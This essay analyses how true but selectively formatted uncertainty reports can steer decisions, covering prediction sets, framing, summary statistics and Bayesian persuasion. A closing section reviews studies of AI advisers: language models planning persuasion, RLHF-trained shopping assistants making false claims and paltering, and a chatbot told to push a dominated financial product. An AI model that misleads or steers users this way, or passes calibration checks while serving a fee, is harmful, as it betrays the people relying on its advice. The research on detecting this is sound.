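A cautious doctor might consider only the diagnoses in the prediction set and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. This doctor sends the patient home after seeing the 85% set, prescribes antibiotics after the 90% set and orders a biopsy after the 95% set, although all three sets meet their stated coverage levels.

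With the exact probabilities, a doctor could instead compare average losses, which are 3.8 for sending the patient home, 4.72 for antibiotics and 6 for a biopsy. Sending the patient home is therefore best. If a missed cancer counted as 100 instead of 50, the biopsy would be best. The cautious doctor's choices would be the same in both cases, because a list has no probabilities with which to weight the losses.

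The cautious rule can still be right for some people. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider a decision-maker who wants the best payoff they can count on with probability 1 − α, and who knows only that the sets contain the truth at least that often. Many populations are consistent with that knowledge, including some where the worst diagnosis on the list is common. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below one half, guarding against the worst listed outcome gives the best guarantee across all those populations.

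In this theory, α is the decision-maker's own tolerance for risk. Given the full forecast for the patient with the lump, a doctor who accepted a 10% chance of doing worse than planned would prescribe antibiotics, while one who accepted only 5% would order a biopsy. A predictor that gives the first doctor a 95% set replaces that doctor's tolerance with a stricter one.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays, with software making the decisions instead of doctors. The test had four conditions and four actions, with payoffs from 0 to 10. Software that maximised the average payoff using calibrated probabilities took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Using sets with a 2% miss rate and the cautious rule brought this below 10% and lowered the average payoff by less than 5%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a missed case matters to the doctor.

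### Three ways to steer with width

The simplest way is to choose one level for everybody. A maker who earns a fee for each biopsy would choose 95%, and a hospital short of biopsy appointments would choose 85%. Intervals work similarly. A ward manager who keeps a bed free until the end of the interval will reserve it for eight days for the patient above, and for longer at a higher level.

The predictor could also choose the level case by case, after seeing the forecast. This can break the guarantee, because the ranking argument holds only if the predictor treats new patients the same way as earlier ones. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are straightforward, and the 90% sets contain the true diagnosis for all of them but for only 80% of the complicated patients, which averages to 90%. If the predictor switches to exact probabilities for the straightforward patients, doctors see "90%" sets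 only for complicated patients, and those sets are right 80% of the time. The predictor is then misreporting rather than steering, because the 90% label is false for the sets doctors see.

Labels can be true even when the predictor chooses the coverage level case by case. If its probabilities are accurate for every patient with a lump, it could use 95% sets for those whose insurer pays for biopsies and 85% sets for the rest. Each label would be true, but patients with identical forecasts would receive different care.

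Finally, the predictor can label every set "90%" but make the sets wide for some groups and narrow for others. The table shows what the cautious doctor does with 100 patients who all have the forecast above.

| Sets labelled "90%" | Average coverage | Sent home | Antibiotics | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two diagnoses for everyone | 94% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One diagnosis for 70 patients, three for 30 | 90.2% | 70 | 0 | 30 |
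| Three diagnoses for everyone | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under all three rules, at least 90% of the sets contain the true diagnosis on average. A guarantee that held separately for each action would rule out the split between 70 and 30, because only 86% of the sets for patients sent home contain the true diagnosis. Kiyani and colleagues left such a guarantee to future work, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses it. The guarantee would still allow a predictor to list three diagnoses for everyone, so an overseer would also need to look for sets that are wider than necessary.

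Uneven coverage can also benefit the decision-maker. Kiyani and colleagues' method spreads it unevenly on purpose, by solving

maximise E[θ(X, t(X))] subject to E[t(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

Here t(X) is the coverage allotted to a patient with features X, and θ(X, t) is the best payoff the doctor can count on for that patient with probability t. For the patients with lumps, the best allotment at 90% is to list one diagnosis for half of them and two for the other half. Average coverage is then exactly 90%, and the average loss the doctor must plan for falls from 2 to 1. If the maker replaced θ with its own fee, the same calculation would give the most profitable way to steer the doctor.

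Gaps between groups can be large even if nobody intends them. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studied software that identifies plants from photographs. Ordinary 90% sets contained 1.57 species on average, but for 421 of the 1,081 species they included the right answer less than half the time. These were mostly rare species, which have little effect on an average over photographs. Building the sets to cover each species 90% of the time left no species below half, but the average set grew to 780 species. A compromise that favours rare species produced sets of 2.57 species on average and left 180 species below half.

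Ding and colleagues also let the designer give extra weight to chosen species, so that endangered plants appear on more lists while the average guarantee still holds. A clinic's predictor could give extra weight to cancer in the same way. For the patient with the lump, "benign or cancer" is right 92% of the time. Like "benign or infection", it contains two diagnoses and meets the 90% level, but it leads the cautious doctor to order a biopsy instead of prescribing antibiotics. Checking the coverage and length of the lists would not reveal the difference.

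### How the effect depends on the reader

Not every doctor is this cautious. Hullman and colleagues describe several possible strategies for using a prediction set. The table applies four of them to the patient with the lump, using the same losses. It assumes that all patients with lumps have the same forecast, and that the doctor knows beforehand that 86% of them have a benign condition, 8% an infection and 6% cancer.

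| How the doctor reads the set | 85% set | 90% set | 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how often each diagnosis goes with each set | Home | Home | Home |
| Rescales earlier beliefs to match the stated level | Home | Home | Home |
| Treats every listed diagnosis as equally likely | Home | Antibiotics | Biopsy |
| Guards against the worst listed diagnosis | Home | Antibiotics | Biopsy |

Width doesn't affect the best-informed doctor, who knows that the patients are all alike and that the length of the list reveals nothing about any of them. If the forecasts differed, the sets would carry information, and the predictor could influence even this doctor by pooling, within the limits that apply to any reader who uses Bayes' rule.

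The doctor who rescales takes "90%" to mean that the listed diagnoses have a total probability of 90%, and divides it between them in proportion to earlier beliefs. The remaining 10% goes to cancer, the only diagnosis left off the list, which raises this doctor's estimate of cancer from 6% to 10%. The doctor still sends the patient home, because that has an average loss of 5.77, slightly less than the 6 for a biopsy.

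The other two doctors give the width a meaning it does not have. Hullman and colleagues conclude that nobody can specify one best way for someone maximising average payoff to use a prediction set. An overseer therefore can't predict the effect of a given width without finding out how readers use the sets.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the same point with two simulated readers, an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. For patients like the one with the lump, the expert would be right 86%, 94% and 100% of the time with the three sets, and the guesser 86%, 47% and 33%. In their simulations, the very long lists that covered every species worked well only for readers who acted mostly like the expert. Neither reader's score includes the effort of searching a long list, which would count further against wide sets.

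### Experiments with people

The best argument for prediction sets is that people often decide better with them. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran pre-registered experiments with 600 people recruited online, 200 for each of three tasks. Participants identified occupations from photographs shown for one second, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Each person answered 50 questions, either without help or with one of three kinds of prediction set, all aiming for 90% coverage.

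The sets mostly helped people answer correctly. With ordinary conformal sets, the odds of a correct answer were 46% higher for biographies of women and 63% higher for biographies of men than without help. For voices, the odds were 34% higher for women and 36% higher for men. For photographs, the odds were 6% to 34% higher, depending on the age group of the person shown, and some of these gains were not statistically significant.

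Cresswell and colleagues were mainly interested in these differences between groups. Researchers had widely accepted that sets are fair if they have equal coverage for every group, so one version of the sets enforced equal coverage, and the table compares it with the ordinary sets. The benefit ratio is the improvement in odds for the group that gained most divided by the improvement for the group that gained least, so 1 means that every group benefited equally.

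| Task | Benefit ratio, ordinary sets | Benefit ratio, equal coverage | Gap in average set size, ordinary sets | Gap in average set size, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Biographies, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Voices, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Equalising coverage across groups widened the differences in benefit between them in every task. When a model is worse at recognising one group, raising that group's coverage requires listing more answers, and longer lists help less. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 9% lower with equal-coverage sets than with no help, although that difference could be due to chance. Across the nine combinations of task and method, differences in benefit were associated with differences in set size, but not clearly with differences in coverage.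 Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set size instead.

Their finding also makes steering by group harder to spot. A maker who wants wide sets for one group of patients could say that equal coverage requires them, and that might be true if the model's predictions are less accurate for that group.

The experiments compared people who had prediction sets with people who had no help. Nobody saw the model's probabilities, so the results don't show whether sets are better than the fine forecast, which is the comparison that matters for steering. Sets may be better, since the loan specialists did better with a well-placed yes/no message than with a raw score. The experiments also counted every wrong answer equally, whereas a clinic's errors differ greatly in how much harm they do.

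Hullman and colleagues cite earlier work by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people were more accurate when they had to choose an answer from the prediction set. That rule would greatly increase the predictor's control over a doctor's diagnosis. A doctor given the 85% set for the patient with the lump could choose only "benign".

### When the reader does not know the rule

So far, the doctor has known the stated level of each set. If the predictor left it out, the doctor couldn't tell whether a short list came from a strict rule or a lax one. Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the odds are unknown, and many people dislike it. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, ask whether a sender can gain by deliberately creating ambiguity.

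In their example, a regulator tests a bank that is equally likely to be in good or bad health, and an investor can make one of two productive investments, A or B, or speculate. Each cell gives the regulator's payoff first, then the investor's.

| Bank's health | A | B | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Good | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

The investor speculates when the chance that the bank is good is below 20%. If the investor knows the rule, the regulator does best by recommending A for every bad bank and a quarter of the good ones, and B for the rest. When the regulator recommends A, the chance that the bank is good is exactly 20%, so the investor follows the recommendation. The regulator's average payoff is 1.25.

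The regulator could produce the same recommendations by using a fully revealing test three-quarters of the time and otherwise using an uninformative test that always recommends A. Both sides get 1.5 from the revealing test and 0.5 from the uninformative one. The regulator would like to use the revealing test more often, but an investor who knew it was doing so would take a recommendation of A as a stronger sign of bad health and speculate.

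Ambiguity can remove this obstacle. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the regulator could let the choice of test depend on a figure that the bank calculates from private data. An investor who dislikes ambiguity then plans as if the worse test were more likely than it is. If the investor dislikes ambiguity enough, the regulator can use the revealing test four-fifths of the time and the investor will still follow the recommendations. The regulator's average payoff rises to 1.3. The investor gains too, so this kind of ambiguity need not harm the reader.

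It works only if some rule the reader would follow splits into two others, one of which both sides prefer. If the regulator and the investor disagreed about which test was better, the investor's pessimism would work against the regulator. Cheng and colleagues prove that this condition never holds when the reader has only two actions. Such a reader can depart from the best response only by ignoring the message or doing the opposite of what it supports, and better information makes neither more rewarding.

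The clinic's original doctor can only treat or not treat, so ambiguity can't raise the number of treatments above 70, even if the doctor dislikes ambiguity. The doctor with the lump patient has three actions, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the reader makes a plan before the message arrives and keeps to it. In an earlier model by Beauchêne and colleagues, readers could abandon their plans once they saw the message, and the sender benefited from this inconsistency. A busy doctor who responds to each report as it comes in may be more like those readers. If so, having only two actions may protect the doctor less.

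## Summaries and wording

A repair will cost 1 million with probability 0.8 and 11 million with probability 0.2. Its median cost is 1 million and its mean cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 million. Both figures are correct, but a manager who approves any repair costing less than 2 million will approve this one if the predictor reports the median and reject it if the predictor reports the mean.

Which figure the manager needs depends on who pays. If the repair is worth 2 million to the company and the company pays the whole bill, approving it loses 1 million on average, so the mean leads to the right decision. If a contract limited the company's share to 2.5 million, its average cost would be only 1.3 million, and the manager should approve. The mean can also mislead. *Variability Matters* (Wensink, Ahrenfeldt and Möller, 2020) quotes a joke about a statistician who drowned wading through a river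 with an average depth of 50 cm. Similarly, a company that would go bankrupt if the bill were 11 million needs to know that there is a 20% chance of this, which it cannot learn from the mean of 3 million.

A summary can also group different cases together, as a risk band does. Suppose 60 of 100 repairs cost exactly 1 million and the other 40 carry the risk of costing 11 million. All 100 have a median cost of 1 million. Given only the medians, a manager who knows this mix calculates an average cost of 1.8 million and approves every repair, for a total gain of 20 million. With exact forecasts, the manager would approve only the 60 safe repairs and gain 60 million.

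A manager who takes "1 million" to be the whole forecast is in more danger, and would approve all 100 repairs even if every one were risky, losing 100 million on average. A manager who knew the mix and used Bayes' rule would have refused them all.

### The average and the spread around it

A predictor reporting on a treatment can show how precisely it has estimated the average effect, or how much results vary between people. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, call these inferential uncertainty and outcome uncertainty. If individual results have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of an average over n results is σ/√n, so more data shrinks the standard error without reducing the variation between people.

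Participants in the experiments imagined competing to slide a boulder further than an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for each boulder's average slide distance, based on 1,000 slides per boulder. These were about 99 to 101 metres for the standard boulder and 103 to 105 for the special one. Others saw 95% prediction intervals for a single slide, which were about 70 to 130 metres for the standard boulder and 74 to 134 for the special one. The confidence intervals were far apart on the page, while the prediction intervals overlapped almost completely.

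For the first experiment, Hofman and colleagues recruited 2,400 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They analyzed responses from the 1,743 who remained after they removed people who had taken part in an earlier pilot or failed an attention check.

| What participants saw | Average offer for the special boulder | Average estimate of the chance of winning |
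|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 80 Ice Dollars | 86% |
| Prediction intervals | 50 Ice Dollars | 67% |
| *Correct answer* | *17.5 Ice Dollars* | *57%* |

The boulder adds 7 percentage points to the chance of winning 250 Ice Dollars, so the correct offer is 17.5 for someone who cares only about average winnings. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.57 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and their average estimates differed by 1.29. Someone renting out the boulder for 65 Ice Dollars would benefit from showing confidence intervals. The participants were spending imaginary money, which may be one reason both groups offered too much, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups, because they were formed at random.

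The two charts give the same information to anyone who knows the sample size. With 1,000 slides, a reader can multiply the width of the confidence interval by √1,000, or about 32, to get the width of the prediction interval. An ideal reader would therefore make the same offer after seeing either chart. Adding the missing interval to the caption reduced the gap in offers, but participants still offered 72 Ice Dollars when the chart showed confidence intervals and 54 when it showed prediction intervals.

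A second experiment, with 1,830 people after exclusions, tested two more displays. Drawing the confidence intervals on the wider scale of the prediction intervals lowered the average offer from 88 to 70. The average was 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with an animation of randomly drawn slides. When asked to build the full distribution of slides from 100 balls, people in every group placed the averages about right, but those who had seen confidence intervals made the spread too small.

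People shown confidence intervals were also less sensitive to how good the boulder was. Other participants saw a better boulder, with a 76% chance of winning. Among people shown prediction intervals or animations, the estimated chance was 10 points higher for the better boulder than for the weaker one. Among those shown confidence intervals, it was only 3 points higher, partly because many estimates for the weaker boulder were already near 100%.

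The choice of format can mislead experts too. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the average, the spread of outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the average could greatly overestimate treatment effects. Showing both made participants' perceptions more accurate and, on average, appeared to leave their other impressions of the results unchanged.

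Confidence intervals still suit decisions that depend mainly on an average, such as a team's choice to rent boulders for thousands of slides or a health ministry's choice to buy a drug for a whole population. The clinic's doctor treats one patient at a time and so needs to know the spread of outcomes. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) warns that when charts emphasise averages, readers may overlook the uncertainty and judge an effect by the distance between two marks.

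### "Half the risk" or "0.1 points"

Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of an illness from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The relative risk reduction is 50%, and the absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points. The predictor can truthfully report that the treatment halves the risk, or that doctors must treat 1,000 people to prevent one case.

The relative figure leaves out the starting risk. A treatment that halves a risk prevents 200 cases per 1,000 people if the risk starts at 40%, but only one if it starts at 0.2%. If the side effects are as bad as five extra cases per 1,000 people, a patient should accept the treatment when the starting risk is 40% and refuse it when the starting risk is 0.2%. A patient told only that the treatment "halves the risk" can't tell which to do. A patient who also knows the starting risk can calculate the absolute reduction, and so loses nothing by being given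 the relative figure.

A predictor can describe a benefit in relative terms and a harm in absolute terms. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of an illness from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and raises the risk of a side effect from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The predictor could truthfully report that the treatment "halves the risk of illness and adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of side effects". The benefit and the harm affect the same number of people, but the benefit sounds much larger.

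Professional readers may not make the conversion. The online survey *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* found that clinicians had a poor grasp of vaccine efficacy, a relative measure, and often made mistakes with high confidence. Most also failed to calculate the probability of illness after a positive test. The clinic's doctor must apply Bayes' rule in the same way to interpret a label such as "high". The survey did not compare different wordings of one result, so it does not measure how far a predictor could exploit this gap in skill.

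### Gains, losses and words for chance

"A 30% chance of illness" and "a 70% chance of no illness" state the same fact, yet people respond differently to the two wordings in such pairs, which psychologists call a framing effect. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie say it is a robust finding that people favour a treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die. According to the reference entry *Framing Effects*, researchers commonly take such effects as evidence that human decisions are incoherent.

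Suppose a doctor in the clinic is sensitive to wording. The doctor acts as though the risk of illness were 12 percentage points (a figure invented for this example) higher than reported when the report gives the chance of illness, and 12 points lower when it gives the chance of no illness. With a treatment threshold of 40%, the doctor treats 60 patients if every report gives the chance of illness and 10 if every report gives the chance of no illness. The gain is 3 with the first wording and 4 with the second, compared with 6 for a doctor who ignores the wording. Every reported probability is exact, so the reports would pass a calibration check.

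Words without numbers give the predictor more ways to steer the decision. "Illness is possible", "illness is unlikely" and "illness cannot be ruled out" are all natural descriptions of a 30% risk, but the first and last encourage treatment while "unlikely" discourages it. If the clinic publishes a scale on which "unlikely" means anything below 35%, a doctor who consults the scale can read the word like any other risk band. Doctors who don't consult it will infer a number from ordinary usage, and they may infer different numbers. The predictor can choose a word that fits the published scale but leads a particular doctor to a different number.

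### What a choice of frame gives away

A reader who reacts to a frame may not be making a mistake. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that the reaction can be called irrational only if the frames are equivalent in information as well as in logic. Two frames are equivalent in information when the reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Human speakers often fail to meet this condition because they have reasons for choosing their words.

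In the standard example, people rate minced beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". An older explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative, that "75% lean" implies beef is typically less lean, while "25% fat" implies it is typically less fatty. A shopper who doesn't know what is normal for beef can reasonably use that hint.

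The inference follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's 30% risk is equally likely to be high or low for someone of that age. A colleague says "30% chance of illness" for three-quarters of the patients whose risk is high for their age and for one-quarter of the rest, and otherwise says "70% chance of no illness". When the doctor hears "30% chance of illness", they should raise the probability that the risk is high for the patient's age from 50% to 75%, which might be a good reason to look for a cause.

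When a machine chooses the frame, what a reader can infer from the wording depends on how the machine chooses. If software prints "chance of illness" in every report, its choice of phrase conveys no extra information. A doctor who reads alarm into the phrase is mistakenly applying a habit learned from people to a fixed template. A language model that has learned human usage might say "30% chance of illness" in roughly the situations where a colleague would, in which case the doctor's inference could still be sound.

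The inference fails badly if the machine picks frames for their effect. A predictor that earns a fee for each treatment would mention illness whenever that wording gets a patient treated. Its choice of frame would depend on the fee and the doctor's habits, and would give no further information about the patient. A doctor who knew this would ignore the frame, but a doctor can't tell from a single report how the machine chose it. Even if Sher and McKenzie are right that readers are rational to draw inferences from wording, those readers can still be manipulated. A predictor can gain more by imitating honest speakers when readers have better reason to draw inferences from those speakers' wording.

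### Persuading with an interpretation

A persuader can also influence someone who already has all the data, by suggesting what the data mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed, and initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely.

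In this example, all five start-ups have the same success rate, so the investor should estimate it as (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count. On that view, the estimate is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

In this theory, the investor adopts whichever interpretation makes the known history more probable, given what he or she believed beforehand. A constant success rate gives this exact sequence of failures and successes a probability of 1.7%, while a change in the rate after the second start-up gives it 8.3%. The investor therefore adopts the false interpretation, which makes the history about five times as probable. Random data often contains patterns that a made-up story can fit better than the truth does, and a longer history offers more places to claim that something changed.

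Fit also limits the persuader. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants a client, Pat, to buy a fund that did well last year. Pat believes that 20% of funds are good, and he will invest if he thinks this one has at least a 50% chance of being good. He believes that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad funds 25% of the time, so he expects 35% of all funds to have high returns. After seeing this fund's high returns, he puts the chance that it is good at 0.15/0.35, or 43%, and doesn't invest.

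If the broker claimed that only good funds have high returns, Pat would reject the claim, because high returns would then occur in just 20% of funds and last year's result would be more surprising than under Pat's own view. The broker's best story is that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns. This fits last year's result as well as Pat's view does and raises his belief that the fund is good to 0.20/0.35, or 57%, so he invests.

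Readers in the theory are fairly gullible. They cannot invent their own interpretations, and they do not discount a story because the teller profits from it or chose it after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results are qualitatively the same when readers are more sceptical of biased persuaders. They also find that a persuader does better by sending each reader a private, tailored story than by telling everyone the same one. Competition pushes persuaders towards stories that fit the data too closely, and these stories barely change readers' beliefs.

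Steering, by definition, uses only true statements, so asserting a false interpretation doesn't count. But the entrepreneur could show a chart headed "Last three start-ups: all successful", which is true and suggests the same interpretation. A predictor that chooses where its charts begin can suggest a false interpretation in the same way.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* divides the effect of persuasion on the reader into two parts. The information component is what the reader would gain by moving from their own interpretation to the true one, and the framing component is the gain or loss from then replacing the true interpretation with the persuader's. The effect of the clinic's two bands can be divided similarly, since exact forecasts would be worth 6 to the doctor and the bands take away 3. Steering corresponds to the framing component, which can be harmful even when the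 total effect is positive.

### When beliefs need not average to the prior

A Bayesian reader's beliefs must average to the prior, but a persuader who supplies interpretations can avoid this constraint. Suppose Pat's own view of funds is correct. Without a broker, he would believe that 43% of funds with high returns and 8% of funds with low returns are good, which averages to the correct 20%.

Now let the broker have a story for bad years too, in which good funds always start with low returns because they invest for the long term. The best version that fits as well as Pat's view raises his belief after low returns to 0.20/0.65, or 31%. High returns occur 35% of the time and low returns 65%, so his belief now averages

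0.35 × 57% + 0.65 × 31% = 40%,

which is twice the truth. The stories contradict each other, but Pat needs to hear only the one that suits the year. Aina studies a persuader who must offer interpretations before knowing what the reader will observe. The broker could manage even that, by giving Pat both stories in advance and letting him adopt whichever suits the returns, provided that he breaks ties in the broker's favour.

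Wording can break the same constraint in the clinic. If the predictor reports "a 31% chance of illness" for every patient, the doctor who adds 12 points acts on 43% and treats all 100, for a loss of 9. The report is true and calibrated, but it leads to more treatments than the maximum of 70 for a doctor who uses Bayes' rule, and it leaves this doctor worse off than having no predictor.

How far a predictor can steer a reader then depends on the reader's particular mistakes, which an overseer has to measure because they can't be derived from the forecasts. This difficulty remains even when the predictor means well. *Inform and persuade* (2026) analyses a benevolent expert who chooses what evidence a biased person will see, such as a clinician choosing between malaria tests of different accuracy. Better information can make the person's decisions worse, yet full disclosure is still the expert's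 best policy in that model. The loan specialists did better with a well-placed yes/no message than with the raw score, which suggests that full disclosure is not always best.

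## Evidence on AI systems that advise people

The clinic's predictor works out which grouping earns the most fees, uses it for that reason, and changes how many patients the doctor treats. Researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can plan how to persuade people, whether they mislead people without being told to, and whether people's decisions change as a result. The evidence is strongest on the last question. The studies provide little evidence on whether an AI system would persuade people through its choice of uncertainty format.

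### Can a language model plan persuasion?

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, asked language models to use Bayesian persuasion in ordinary conversation. In one of their examples, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming, which has an 80% chance of working. Bob gains 1 if it works and loses 5 if it doesn't. Without more information, his expected payoff from accepting is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so he should refuse.

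Alice knows whether it will work. She always reports favourably when it will, and 30% of the time when it won't. In 100 such cases, 80 would succeed and 20 would fail, so she would make 80 correct favourable reports and 6 incorrect ones. After a favourable report, Bob should put the chance of success at 80/86, or 93%. Accepting is then worth about 0.58.

Bob cannot observe the rule, so Alice has to describe it. The persuading model does this by giving its probability of being honest or dishonest in each situation. The method allows false statements, since a dishonest sender may misstate the facts.

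He and colleagues tested eight language models as persuaders, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with five language models as receivers. The persuader received the probabilities, the payoffs and the rule in the "explicit" setting, and had to infer them from the story in the "self-derived" setting. Some persuaders showed their calculations and others used only words. The researchers compared both with models that made ordinary appeals and models that used other strategies, such as logical argument.

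| Method | Proposals accepted, explicit setting | Proposals accepted, self-derived setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion with calculations | 82% | 82% |
| Bayesian persuasion in words | 77% | 92% |
| Ordinary appeals | 59% | 79% |
| Other strategies | 60% | 80% |

Stronger receivers resisted ordinary appeals but not calculations. In the explicit setting, GPT-5 accepted 33% of DeepSeek-V3.1's proposals made with ordinary appeals and 99% of those made with calculations. Copying the ability also took little training. He and colleagues fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 1,700 successful examples from DeepSeek-V3.1 for each setting. Its success rate with calculations in the explicit setting rose from 51% to 95%.

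These results show that models can put a persuasion plan into words, but they are weaker evidence that models can find the best plan, because the explicit setting supplied the rule. In the farming example, a different rule would have served Alice better. If she reported favourably in 80% of the bad cases instead of 30%, Bob would still be barely willing to accept, and she could persuade him 96 times in 100 instead of 86.

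The persuaders did not have to follow the rules they described. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both succeeded 98% of the time with calculations in the explicit setting. That is more than any rule could achieve against a Bayesian Bob, although the numbers differ between scenarios. When He and colleagues removed the description of the rule from DeepSeek-V3.1's messages, its success rate fell only to 95%. Removing the payoffs and the updated probability lowered it to 88%. The receivers seem to have responded more to the persuader's arithmetic than to the rule meant to justify it.

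Twenty-five volunteers with backgrounds in AI research also compared pairs of messages on qualities such as persuasiveness and credibility. They preferred a Bayesian message 398 times and another kind 227 times. But one of the five pairings compared the two Bayesian versions with each other, so a Bayesian message was certain to win it. If each pairing received the same number of ratings, Bayesian messages won only about 55% of the remaining comparisons. Several volunteers said the calculations made the message look reasonable, although they had not checked them closely. The volunteers only rated messages and had no decision of their own to make.

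The clinic's predictor can find its best rule without a language model's planning ability. A language model could also explain the result persuasively.

### Do models mislead people without being told to?

An AI system might learn to make misleading statements without its developer asking for them, if training rewards the reactions that such statements produce. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards truth. They compared two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that raters like. Here, the training aimed at users' immediate satisfaction.

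The models acted as shopping assistants. A user might want a television with a particular resolution, but could see only the prices, while the assistant had some or all of the product details. When the cheapest product lacked the desired feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 12% of cases before training and 68% after. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 21% to 85%.

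Those claims were false or unsupported, so they aren't steering. But paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, also rose by 57.8%, the largest increase among the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured. In one example, GPT-4o-mini generated "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" and omitted the fund's high risk. This is close to steering with a summary, since it reports a favourable average and leaves out the spread.

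Training also seems to have made paltering more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse off users were when an answer contained each kind of misleading language, holding the other kinds constant. On their scale, the loss for paltering grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, while the loss for unverified claims barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. These are correlations, and part of the loss may be due to the trained model paltering more when the product is bad. Over 80% of the trained assistant's answers still got the top satisfaction rating.

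The models did not appear to have lost track of the facts. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and treated the probability a model gave to an answer as its internal belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and what the model claims. The index is near 1 when a model's claims have little to do with its beliefs, and it rose by 0.285 after training. It would not necessarily detect steering, because an assistant that mentions only favourable facts can believe everything it claims.

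The paltering figures depend on labels from another model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its labels matched those of the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When at least 80% of the judges agreed, o3-mini always gave the same label as they did.

The training comparison covers two small models from 2023 and 2024, so it cannot show how models released in 2026 behave. The increases were also much smaller on other tasks. Paltering rose by 7.9% in a broader set of advice scenarios and by 4.1% on political questions.

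Liang and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, without retraining them. All four kinds of misleading language became more common when the instructions gave an assistant duties to both a user and an institution with commercial interests. For GPT-4o-mini, paltering rose by 9.7%. Asking the same model to reason before answering also raised paltering, by 11.5%. A paper about a Bayreuth experiment on financial advice cites 2026 work by Wu and colleagues, which found that commercial incentives can lead models to favour expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest.

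### Do people's decisions change?

The Bayreuth experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), measured the effect on people directly. Online participants set up a six-period savings plan. They first chose how much of 100 currency units to invest per period, then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per period and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per period and 3% of the final value.

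The better provider depends only on the amount invested. Someone investing 100 per period keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with provider A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with provider B. Both amounts then earn the same index return, so provider B is better whatever the index does. For someone investing less than about 67, provider A is always better. Economists call the worse option "dominated".

Some investors received no advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one randomly chosen provider. The chatbot appeared either as a neutral adviser or as a service from the investor's bank. In the bank version, investors knew that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice, but they didn't know which choice would earn it. Another group talked to human advisers, who each earned a commission if the investor picked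 the provider assigned to that adviser.

| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the dominated one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
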